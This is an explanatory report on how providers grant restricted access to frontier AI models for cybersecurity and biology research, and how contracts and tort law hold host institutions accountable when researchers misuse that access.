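# Institutional accountability for researchers who misuse restricted access to frontier AI models

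## What is restricted access to a frontier AI model, and who gets it through an institution?

Restricted access to a frontier AI model is permission to use a model, or a version of a model with fewer safeguards, that the developer does not offer to the general public. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. The provider is the company that develops the model, grants access to it and can withdraw that access.

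The main candidates for restricted access are biologists and computer security specialists, because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. To fix a flaw in a program, for example, a specialist often has to show first that an attack on it works. Providers therefore run trusted access programmes, in which they check who applicants are and what they want the model for. OpenAI's checks borrow from banking's Know Your Customer (KYC) rules, which require a supplier to verify its customers before serving them (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, 2026). For the riskiest models, providers often also want the applicant to have a host institution, meaning a university, institute, laboratory or company that employs, hosts or sponsors the researcher.

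### Why a provider can take access back

A trained model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that they have no practical way to recall them. A user can copy the file, retrain the model so that it stops refusing, and run it on a private machine where nobody else sees the requests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, mentions security researchers who complain that limits on their own tier of access leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

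Other providers keep the weights to themselves. The researcher sends a request through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model runs on servers that the provider or a cloud partner controls, and the researcher receives only the answer. The provider can filter the request, record it, and close the account the next day. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from the public after a US government order. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that the European cyber agency ENISA, which had been invited to a closed Anthropic programme, also lost its place. Anthropic later restored Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

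Access revocation of this kind reaches only future use. A researcher who already has a working attack program or a laboratory protocol keeps it.

### What fewer safeguards means

A restricted model is sometimes the public model without some of its safeguards. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2 and describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has cybersecurity and biology safeguards that Mythos lacks. When those safeguards flag a question, a less capable model often answers instead. Anthropic says that without such limits, people could misuse the model to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

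In August 2026, OpenAI compared how often its models complied with requests typical of people defending computer systems, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported a rate of 1.5% for the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version for approved customers. The rate was only 2.0% for an intermediate tier, although Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described that tier as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Presumably most refusals come from the model's training, and removing the guardrails changes little.

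The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes an earlier demonstration in which OpenAI asked three versions of GPT-5.5 for the same exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. The public model refused, the middle tier wrote the code with documentation, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also attacked and took over a test server.

Even the loosest versions have some limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* promises more detailed answers in dual-use areas, where the same knowledge can heal or harm, but still blocks answers associated with weaponisation.

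### The programmes in late 2026

Cybersecurity has the most developed system of tiers. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave access to an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations at first and roughly 200 by June. It now takes applications instead. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each with access to the Mythos models and less restricted versions of two other model families.

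| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

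Universities may apply as organisations. An independent researcher can get into the lowest tier with a passport and perhaps a live selfie. Anthropic gives higher tiers of access only to institutions, and for Specialized Access it reviews each one in collaboration with the US government. Mythos 5.2 remains restricted. When Anthropic extended it to a government cloud service on 30 November 2026, only verified public-sector security teams could use it.

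OpenAI has relied less on institutions. It opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. By April the programme was expanding to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, Help Net Security reported. Now called Daybreak Access, it has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which gives access to general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards. Daybreak Red gives access to the specialised cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, is not available to the public. It went to selected Red customers in November 2026, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’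 cybersecurity rating*.

In the life sciences the institution is the normal way in. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a family of models that help with tasks such as analysing genetic data and planning experiments. The family has two access tiers:

- Rosalind Discovery covers everyday scientific work and uses the existing Rosalind 5.5 model with its own biological safeguards.
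- Rosalind Research covers frontier biology and includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use.

OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, apparently because Research requires a harder review. OpenAI seems to accept the institution's standing in place of some of its own monitoring. If so, oversight of Research users depends heavily on what the institution does.

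A company applies for GPT-Rosalind through a representative authorized to speak for it. At a US university without an enterprise agreement, the principal investigator (the senior researcher who leads the laboratory) or a designated lab lead applies. In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable models still blocked professional biology questions, but *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was working with the US government to set up a Mythos programme for life scientists. Researchers can now apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

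Outside safety evaluators, a smaller group, test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines access to include a model's internals as well as its answers. It argues that access makes outside research and assessment of AI systems possible, but concedes that broad access can conflict with keeping a system secure. The best-known evaluator is the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Decoder reported that earlier in 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten runs and Mythos in three.

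An evaluator's access depends on the provider's goodwill. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the UK institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Independent safety researchers usually get much less access. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* gives them API credits under its ordinary usage policies and directs anyone who thinks they were suspended by mistake to an appeal form.

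Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public on 30 September 2026, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

### Four kinds of misuse

Misuse means use that breaks the terms of access. Some breaches are much more serious than others, so a penalty that suits one may be absurd for another.

Harmful use is use that the safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids, for example, modifying a biological agent so that it spreads more easily. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported biological weapons development. Harmful use is often hard to identify from the request alone. Anthropic's policy permits a researcher to look for vulnerabilities in a system only with the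 owner's authorisation, but authorised and unauthorised requests may be worded identically.

Using a model outside its approved purpose doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. For example, a security firm approved to test its own software might run the model on a client's network with the client's consent. Anthropic's cyber programme requires separate approval for customer work, and Anthropic treats doing that work without approval as grounds for removal.

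Sharing credentials means letting someone else use an approved person's account. A postdoctoral researcher who lends a login to a friend in another department is sharing credentials, even if only to spare the friend some paperwork. OpenAI bans the practice for GPT-Rosalind, and its guidance adds that one laboratory's approval does not cover everyone else with an email address from the same university. Sharing is harmful because it lets someone the provider has not checked use the model without the provider's knowledge.

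Distillation copies a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers and training a second model to imitate them. A laboratory might do this to get a cheap private model for its own field. Anthropic prohibits training an AI model on its models' outputs without permission, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups seeking to distil its models. The copy has its own weights, so the provider cannot revoke access to any abilities that were successfully copied.

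### The institution's part, and two routes of punishment

An institution's control over a researcher depends on the relationship between them, which can take several forms. The simplest is employment. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, took part in Anthropic's early programme, and one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days. An employer like this assigns the work and can dismiss the person who does it.

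A university often has less control over its researchers, because it hosts doctoral students and visitors whom it may not employ. On ordinary, unrestricted academic plans, such people can get access through one scientist. The University of Rhode Island told its staff that one eligible scientist could add up to 25 laboratory members to a Claude plan, including students and collaborators. University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says that students can join by invitation but cannot apply independently. If a restricted programme worked the same way, the principal investigator would be vouching for people the provider had barely checked.

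An institution may also sponsor access for someone it does not employ. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit, will have £100 million in OpenAI credits for advanced models and will work with academic institutions. If the lab let a visiting university scientist use its access, it would be responsible for another institution's employee. OpenAI's guidance limits GPT-Rosalind to internal work by "authorized personnel" but does not specify whether that includes visitors.

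Finally, the institution may be the contracting customer, the party that accepts the provider's terms. The customer can also hold any of the other roles, or it can be a separate body, as when a company holds the contract and a subcontractor's staff do the work. At a university, the customer may be one laboratory or the whole organisation, which determines how many uninvolved people a penalty affects.

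An institutional sanction is a penalty imposed on the host institution for a researcher's conduct, or by the institution on the researcher. The provider can punish the institution, most obviously by revoking its access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. One of its administrative rules also has collective consequences, on a small scale. If an organisation on its developer platform exceeds its user limit in the two upper tiers, every workspace loses the programme's access until the number of users falls back within the limit.

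The institution can instead punish the researcher by removing them from the approved group, opening a misconduct case, or ending their appointment. Providers count on institutions to do this. In its *Request access* form for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI looks for applicants with clear processes for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named individual accountable for safety.

A provider can ban the researcher directly, but a banned person may return through a colleague's account or a new employer's. Anthropic therefore also forbids users to give access to anyone it has banned. Only someone close to the researcher is likely to notice such a return, and the institution is closer than the provider. Whether the institution will look for it, and act on what it finds, depends partly on what it stands to lose. Can punishing the institution, or relying on it to punish its own people,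 deter researchers from misusing restricted access?

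## What does an institution agree to when its researchers get access?

Providers usually ask the institution to accept a contract before its researchers can use models with looser safeguards, but a professor can often sign up for an ordinary research plan alone. OpenAI's terms for biologists are a useful first example because the company prints them on its public application form.

### OpenAI's biology addendum

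OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* combines that form with a seven-clause contract. It covers the company's mainline models, while GPT-Rosalind has a separate access route. The contract is an addendum to the institution's existing agreement with OpenAI or, if there isn't one, to the standard services agreement. The "Customer" who makes the promises is the organisation, not the researcher.

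The customer's first obligation is to warrant that everything on the form is true "in all respects" and to tell OpenAI about material changes for as long as it uses the programme. Giving a false or misleading answer, or failing to report in writing that an answer has gone out of date, is a material breach, which usually means one serious enough for the other side to end the contract.

Such a breach of the addendum is also a breach of the main agreement. Suppose a university has bought ChatGPT for the whole campus under that agreement, and one laboratory forgets to report that the safety lead named on its form has left. The wording leaves room for OpenAI to end the campus deal over this, though that would be an extreme overreaction.

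The person who signs promises only that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable diligence. The institution's own warranty has no such qualification, so the institution can be in breach even if the signer was honest and careful.

Clause 3 limits use to "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" biology research that the customer described in its application. The examples are broad, and include vaccine development, genomics, regulatory work and supervised teaching, but each project must still match the application. If a laboratory wins approval to study bacterial enzymes and a doctoral student uses the model for a side project on a plant virus, OpenAI can treat that as a breach by the university, even if the work is harmless and publishable. The words "institutionally authorized" also bring the university's internal rules into the contract.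 A project that skipped a required biosafety review presumably doesn't qualify, so a paperwork failure that was once an internal matter now gives OpenAI grounds to act.

Clause 4 concerns how the institution runs itself. OpenAI looks for similar arrangements in GPT-Rosalind applicants, but here the customer promises that, throughout its participation, it has:

- misconduct policies and channels for reporting, such as an anonymous line;
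- controls on insider risk, the danger from people who already have legitimate access, such as periodic reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate;
- a named lead who watches for insider threats and proactively oversees use of the programme.

Most American research universities already have misconduct offices because federal funders require them. But the federal definition of research misconduct covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so the office may decide that a scientist who lends out a login is outside its authority. The named lead is probably a bigger change. Universities have biosafety officers who inspect laboratories, but few seem to employ someone to oversee how professors use AI models.

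These promises make it easier for OpenAI to blame the institution as well as the researcher. If a researcher misuses the model and nobody had reviewed the access list, OpenAI could treat the missing review as the institution's own breach, without showing that a review would have prevented the misuse.

The same clause requires the customer to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse or compromise, or any violation of the terms. The clause sets no minimum level of seriousness, so the borrowed login counts. A university inquiry usually takes weeks or months, so the notice has to go out before anyone has established what happened.

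The addendum also leaves unclear whose suspicion starts the notice period. If a labmate becomes suspicious on Friday and the compliance office hears about it on Monday, OpenAI could argue that the notice was late. The addendum offers no lighter treatment to an institution that reports promptly, so an administrator has some reason to prefer to think that nothing reportable has happened, although concealing a violation would be another breach.

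OpenAI's main power is in Clause 5, which lets it take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, add conditions, or go to court for damages or an order. None of this requires a proven breach. OpenAI could suspend a whole university over a rumour about one student, and the addendum provides no hearing or appeal. Universities may find this hard to accept, because they normally give an accused researcher notice and a chance to reply. But a provider that suspects someone of weapons work needs to be able to suspend the account before a committee meets.

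Clause 6 is an indemnity, which means the institution promises to cover whatever OpenAI must pay to a third party, including reasonable legal fees, because someone used the approved credentials in a way that violates the terms. The institution must also defend OpenAI, which normally means paying for its defence from the start of the case. If a researcher used the model to help make a toxin and an injured bystander sued OpenAI, the company could pass the bill to the university even if the university had done everything right. OpenAI doesn't limit the promise to misuse by the institution's own people, so an outsider who stole a login might trigger it too.

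The clause sets no limit on the institution's liability. It overrides anything to the contrary in the main agreement, so a liability cap there may not protect the institution. The clause does not cover OpenAI's own losses. If a laboratory distilled a model and OpenAI lost business as a result, OpenAI would have to pursue that claim on other grounds.

A government entity is exempt from the indemnity only if the law prohibits it from agreeing to one. Many US state universities face such prohibitions, though the rules vary by state, so a private university could carry a risk that a public one doesn't for the same research. A court might not enforce the indemnity as written, even against a private university. The exemption covers only the indemnity, so OpenAI can cut off a state university's access as quickly as any other university's.

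OpenAI can change the terms on reasonable notice, and posting a new version on the form's web page counts as notice. An institution would therefore need to check the page regularly to be sure of seeing changes. If it keeps using the programme, it accepts the new terms, though they don't apply retroactively.

### How GPT-Rosalind relies on the customer

The institution's own controls matter more with GPT-Rosalind because the model refuses less. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), the company's public account of the model's abilities and safeguards. Trusted access is the primary safeguard.

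The model still has some built-in limits. OpenAI trained it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it keeps the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, the general model from which OpenAI developed it. These refusals probably work best against people who are open about what they want. A trained virologist with bad intentions could ask a series of questions that each look like ordinary virology.

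OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block potentially unsafe answers in real time on its more widely available flagship models. It still looks for misuse with classifiers, account-level and organisation-level indicators, information from customers and, in some cases, specialist review. But without live blocking, OpenAI may detect a dangerous answer only after the researcher has received it.

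GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is only fairly modestly more capable than the public model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested it on finding errors in 52 laboratory protocols that are not available online, with three questions for each, and it scored 53.3%, against 44.1% for GPT-5.5. On a virology troubleshooting test it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, at 51.2% against 53.7%, and OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology or on creating biological threats. The company nevertheless classes both models as High capability in biology and chemistry, one step below Critical, the top rating. An attacker would probably choose GPT-Rosalind-5.5 over the public model more for its lower refusal rate than for its extra knowledge.

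An approved institution must restrict the model to authorised users with a legitimate need, give each of them no more access than the work requires, train them when they join, and remove them when their need ends. It must also maintain strong identity checks and insider-risk controls. A pharmaceutical company probably does most of this already, but a university laboratory has summer students, visitors who stay for a month, and doctoral students who graduate but keep working on a paper, and someone has to remove each of them at the right time.

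OpenAI warns that, on workspaces with custom roles, a user can keep access through one role after an administrator has switched it off in another. An administrator who checks only one role may wrongly think that a former student can no longer open the model.

Access lists keep strangers out, but they can't show whether an approved biologist has a good reason for asking a particular question. A colleague who knows the project might be able to tell. If the institution's safety lead is an administrator who has never met the research group, the institution may meet OpenAI's requirements while adding very little protection.

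The June card describes a research preview for selected organisations. In an 11 September update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI announced that the model had left preview and was available worldwide to eligible organisations. The wider release presumably brings in institutions with less experience of such controls. OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, so it is unclear whether that model also runs without live blocking. In Enterprise workspaces, the new model is off by default for a two-week preview, during which an administrator can enable it for approved users.

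### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme puts more emphasis on technical controls. An organisation applying for Defense Access, the lowest tier, must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will also need phishing-resistant authentication, and Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, limits on outbound network traffic, accounts on the organisation's own domain and devices that the organisation controls. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

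A university department where everyone works on a personal laptop would struggle to qualify for any tier above the lowest. Anthropic's developer console checks some required settings itself and keeps a workspace inactive until they are in place. For other controls, such as background checks, Anthropic seems to rely mainly on the institution's statement that it has them.

The institution also decides who gets in. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic issues a grant to the organisation, which must then assign it to a group of people. In the two higher tiers, an institution can add only members of the team named in its application. Anthropic doesn't vet each newcomer again, so adding the wrong person is the institution's mistake.

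By default, customers must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Applicants accept the rest of the terms in the company's Verification Portal. The public guide includes no deadline for reporting incidents and no indemnity. A university lawyer apparently couldn't compare the terms with OpenAI's until someone applied.

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a study of how academics get access to AI, lists a standard term of 365 days for Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and a shorter term of about 182 days for high-risk access. It classes liability as "shared". A fixed term lets a provider decline to renew an institution's access without accusing anyone.

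### Plans that a principal investigator can open

Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) involves the institution much less. A principal investigator at an accredited university or non-profit research institute applies for the plan and assigns its 1 to 25 seats within the laboratory. Standard seats are free for the first year for an initial 10,000 scientists.

The offer's terms don't require a signature from the university, and they don't include a misconduct channel, a named safety lead or a 24-hour deadline, although Anthropic's general commercial terms also apply. Anthropic can revoke the offer if the investigator obtained it with inaccurate information, and it can suspend or terminate the account for abuse, such as adding ineligible people to get more discounted seats. Losing the account would affect the laboratory, but the dean might never learn that the account had existed.

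This light treatment makes sense because the plan doesn't provide restricted access. In August 2026, Anthropic limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models for the time being. The plan's terms therefore differ from OpenAI's biology addendum partly because the plan covers an ordinary product, while the addendum covers a more dangerous one.

OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan is harder to explain in this way. It gives access to a restricted biology model, yet someone in the laboratory both applies for access and controls who can use the model. The laboratory has to go through a university administrator or OpenAI's account team only if the university has an OpenAI Enterprise agreement. The plan's separate eligibility and verification requirements may involve the university in some other way. Still, whether a central administrator handles the request seems to depend on which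 software the university has bought rather than on how dangerous the research is.

It is often unclear who answers for misuse under the simpler plans. Lavinda screened 15 publicly documented ways for academics to get AI models or computing power, and kept the ten that met preset criteria on 19 September 2026. Six came from AI companies, and the rest from a public agency, two universities and a consortium. AI models then helped classify each programme from saved copies of its public pages, in two passes that had no access to each other's results.

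In one pass, five of the ten programmes did not state who was liable for the use of the model and for people added later. In the other pass, the count was seven. The difference came mainly from whether responsibility for administering an account counted as liability for what happens on it. Anthropic's scientist plan was read as making the principal investigator liable in one pass and as not assigning liability in the other.

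The two passes gave the same answer on liability for only six of the ten programmes. Cohen's kappa was 0.355, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This is weak agreement, and because both passes rely on AI models, they may also share mistakes. The range of five to seven programmes that leave liability out is better evidence that the terms are vague than of the exact number.

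The figure also provides little evidence about restricted models in particular, because most of the ten programmes offer ordinary seats, credits or computing time, and OpenAI's biology addendum was not among them. Apart from the programmes where both passes found nothing, the two passes agreed on liability only for Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which is also the clearest example of restricted access in the group. This one case could easily be a coincidence, but it fits the rest of the evidence, which suggests that providers spell out responsibility when they consider the model dangerous.

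Across the ten programmes, Lavinda found just three hidden conditions that only an institution could meet, having expected many. The bigger gaps concerned what happens after approval. Six programmes did not say how long access lasts, and in eight or nine the public terms did not make clear that a researcher with an award could begin the intended work without a further step by the institution.

### Who can sign for a university?

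The signer of OpenAI's biology form declares that they have authority to sign for the customer and have obtained all necessary internal approvals. Most professors don't have that authority, because a university's governing board typically delegates the power to sign contracts to specific officers, often in procurement, legal affairs or the sponsored research office. A professor who accepts terms on the university's behalf may be breaking its rules without knowing it.

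OpenAI's institutional route for GPT-Rosalind has a second step that might catch this. After the organisation's representative applies, a verified owner or administrator separately accepts the terms, acknowledges the prices and authorises activation. But an "owner" is a person with certain permissions in OpenAI's software, and could easily be an IT manager with no more power than the professor to sign a contract for the university.

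A researcher can make a promise on an institution's behalf just by applying for access. Applicants to Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives out credits for research projects, grant Anthropic publicity rights on behalf of "yourself and the entity or team you are associated with". These rights include using names and photographs in advertising, worldwide and in perpetuity. A postdoc probably lacks the authority to grant them for a university.

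In common-law countries, a signature generally binds an organisation if the signer had actual authority. It can also bind the organisation if the organisation's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the signer had authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. The signer's own assurance is not enough. A university might also ratify the deal later, for example by knowingly keeping the benefits after learning the terms.

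If a professor ticks OpenAI's box without the university's permission, the university may be able to argue that it never agreed to the indemnity or the 24-hour deadline. The declaration of authority only partly protects OpenAI, because a person without authority can make a false declaration. The professor could then be personally liable. The university's argument matters much less for access revocation, since OpenAI can in practice close the account whether or not the university validly agreed to anything.

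Lavinda, a professor who held a 25-seat scientific workspace at a US university, asked the university whether supervised students could use it with public or unrestricted data, and what approval they would need. Under the university's policy, staff were to contact information technology services before acquiring even free AI products, and vendor management would review the request. The system generated a ticket, but Lavinda had received no substantive reply eighteen days later, and still had none when the study came out.

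This is one request at one university, so it can't show how common such delays are. The account comes from Lavinda, who was waiting for the answer, and so does the date of the request, which the saved screenshots don't show. Eighteen days is not very long for university administration, and staff may have been working on the question without Lavinda knowing.

A researcher can follow a university's published procedure for software and still not find anyone who will say yes or no. A slow answer about software doesn't prove that the same university would miss OpenAI's 24-hour reporting deadline, because many universities have a separate team for security incidents. But that team can only report a borrowed login if someone in the laboratory realises that it counts as an incident and knows whom to tell.

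## Who is legally liable when a researcher misuses the access?

The access contract binds the provider and its customer, but the victim of misuse usually isn't a party to it. Suppose a laboratory has access to a restricted cybersecurity model for testing medical software on isolated machines. A postdoc uses it to break into a real hospital's network, and the hospital loses $4 million in repairs and cancelled treatment. The hospital has no contract with anyone involved, so it has to rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and find someone who is both legally responsible and able to pay.

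### The researcher and the principal investigator

The postdoc is the easiest person to blame. Breaking into a computer is a crime, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some victims sue for their losses. The postdoc will probably argue that the hospital gave permission or that somebody else was using the account. If four people in the laboratory knew the password, the hospital may struggle to prove which of them broke in.

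A victim may be unable to identify the individual responsible. Computerworld New Zealand's *IBM sued over multiple hacking email server* describes a lawsuit by the law firm Butera & Andrews, whose investigators had traced attacks to a computer at an IBM site in North Carolina. The firm blamed an unknown IBM employee. It asked the court to make IBM disclose information about the attacks and sought damages, including $61,000 in costs.

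The hospital won't recover much money from the postdoc, even if it can identify them and has good evidence. At a salary of $65,000, the postdoc would need more than sixty years' gross pay to cover $4 million, and personal liability insurance normally excludes deliberate harm.

The principal investigator may have more money than the postdoc but isn't the postdoc's employer, even if the investigator chose the postdoc and assigns all the work. Both usually work for the university. The investigator is therefore liable only for their own conduct, such as lending out a password or ignoring a warning, and will usually argue that they had no reason to suspect anything.

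### When an employer is liable for an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong an employee commits in the course of employment, even if the employer was not at fault. 11KBW's *Vicarious liability* explains that English courts examine whether the relationship is one that can create this liability and whether the wrong is closely enough connected to that relationship. For an ordinary employee, the argument is mostly about the connection.

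The UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) concerned Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at a supermarket chain who bore a grudge over a verbal warning he received in July 2013. That November, Morrisons assigned him to send payroll data for its entire workforce to its outside auditors. He did so but kept a copy, which he put on a public file-sharing site early in 2014. He also sent the file anonymously to three newspapers, one of which alerted Morrisons.

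Skelton had exposed the data of 99,998 employees, according to 5RB's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020). He went to prison for eight years, and 9,263 current and former employees sued Morrisons. The trial judge found that Morrisons was vicariously liable for what Skelton did, though it was not itself at fault. The Court of Appeal agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Under its "close connection" test, an employer is liable only if the wrong was so closely connected with the employee's authorised work that a court can fairly treat it as part of that work. Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data to the auditors, and publishing it online was not part of that task. The lower courts had relied on the unbroken chain of events from the task to the leak, but the Supreme Court held that a link in time or causation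 was not enough, and neither was the fact that the job had given him the opportunity to leak the data.

Skelton's motive also mattered, because he was pursuing a vendetta against his employer rather than doing its business badly. The lower courts had treated motive as irrelevant because of a remark in *Mohamud*, a 2016 case in which a petrol station worker assaulted a customer. The Supreme Court explained that the remark applied only to an employee who was already purporting to act on the employer's business.

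Access to a restricted model resembles access to the payroll file, since the employer provides it for one purpose and an insider can use it for another. If the postdoc attacked the hospital out of a personal grudge, an English court would probably not hold the university vicariously liable, even though the postdoc had access to the model only because of the job. The university would more likely be liable if the postdoc had permission to study the hospital's network and carelessly crashed it. The risk of liability would fall between these two cases if the postdoc broke in without permission to get data for the laboratory's next paper.

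Vicarious liability is a rather weak incentive for institutions to prevent the worst misuse, because an institution is more likely to have to pay for harm caused by an overenthusiastic researcher than by a saboteur, whom providers presumably fear most.

### The American scope-of-employment rule

American courts use a similar idea, called scope of employment, but the details vary by state. Many courts start from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. vLex's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008) sets out that Restatement's three main conditions: the conduct must be the kind of work the employee does for the employer, happen largely within the authorised time and place, and be at least partly meant to serve the employer. The D.C. Court of Appeals confirmed in *Trump v. Carroll* that Washington, DC generally follows this version.

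According to a casebook on H2O, an open platform for law textbooks, the newer Restatement (Third) covers work that the employer assigned or controlled. It excludes an independent course of action that the employee did not intend to serve the employer. It also drops the separate condition about time and place, which probably makes sense for AI models because a researcher can use one from home at midnight.

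The words "at least partly" could matter a lot in a university because academics often work for both the laboratory and their own careers. A postdoc who wanted hospital data for a joint paper could easily meet the condition about purpose, but the university would argue that it did not hire the postdoc to break into working hospitals.

California courts go further than many others. Justia's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*, which reproduces the state's model jury instruction and notes, includes a test that can make an employer liable for misconduct it could reasonably have foreseen. A mainly selfish motive doesn't by itself put an act outside the scope of employment. A hospital that was attacked could therefore argue that a company which pays people to write attack programs can predict that an employee will eventually use one. But California courts don't accept every such argument. In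 *Lisa M.*, one of the cases behind the instruction, the state's Supreme Court refused to hold a hospital vicariously liable for a technician who molested a patient during an ultrasound examination.

### Students, visitors and sponsored outsiders

These rules developed around employees, but many people in a university laboratory are not employees, or are employed only part-time. A doctoral student may be a paid research assistant for twenty hours a week and work on a thesis for the rest. If the student misuses a model on a Sunday, the university can argue that the student was not working as an employee at the time. In the United States, enrolment alone generally doesn't make someone the university's employee or agent.

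English law is more flexible about the relationship. In *MXX v A Secondary School* (2023), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who spent one week at a school and abused a pupil. He was 18 and on work experience, according to Marnham and Warner (2023), in *MXX v A Secondary School [2023] EWCA Civ 996*. The court found that his position was "akin to employment", according to 7BR's *Adam Weitzman KC appears in the Court of Appeal* (2023), but the school still won. He had no pastoral responsibility for or authority over the pupils he dealt with, so the abuse was not closely connected with the role the school had given him.

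A university might similarly avoid vicarious liability for a summer student with a login, because it gave the student a narrow task and almost any serious misuse falls outside it. An institution may therefore find it easier to avoid liability for people to whom it gives less responsibility, even though a junior person with a powerful model can do as much damage as a senior one.

A visiting scientist's home university pays the salary, while the host controls the laboratory and the account, so each can say that the other was the real employer. A court would probably look at which of them controlled the work in question, and it may find that neither did.

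An institute that lends its access to a self-employed outside researcher could argue that it is not vicariously liable for the researcher's misuse. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants*, the Supreme Court found a bank not vicariously liable for a self-employed doctor who examined its job applicants. Old Square Chambers' *WM Morrison Supermarkets Plc v Various Claimants* (2021) discusses that case alongside *Morrisons*.

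### Negligent supervision

The hospital can also claim that the institution itself was careless. Under the Restatement (Third), an employer is liable if it negligently selected, trained, retained or supervised the person who caused the harm. The H2O casebook gives the example of a pizza business that hires a driver despite knowing that the driver likes to drive blindfolded. This claim doesn't require the wrongdoer to have been serving the employer, so it can succeed where a vicarious liability claim fails.

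Institutions usually argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. In a New York case, a nurse recognised a patient as her sister-in-law's boyfriend, looked up his records and texted the sister-in-law that he had a sexually transmitted disease. The clinic fired her, and the patient sued the clinic. Federal courts dismissed his other claims, including one for negligent hiring and supervision, and found that the clinic could not have foreseen what she did. They then asked New York's highest court whether the clinic might still be directly liable for the breach of confidentiality.

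Pigott (2014), writing for the majority in *Doe v Guthrie Clinic, Ltd*, held that the clinic was not liable for a nurse's leak of patient information. The nurse had acted for purely personal reasons, and the majority did not want to make clinics liable for every leak regardless of fault. It thought that claims for negligent supervision or inadequate policies already gave clinics enough reason to take care.

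Judge Rivera dissented. Patients have to hand over their records to get treatment and have no control over which staff see those records, and phones make leaks easy. Rivera would have let the patient sue the clinic directly for failing to prevent a leak, even by an employee acting outside the scope of the job.

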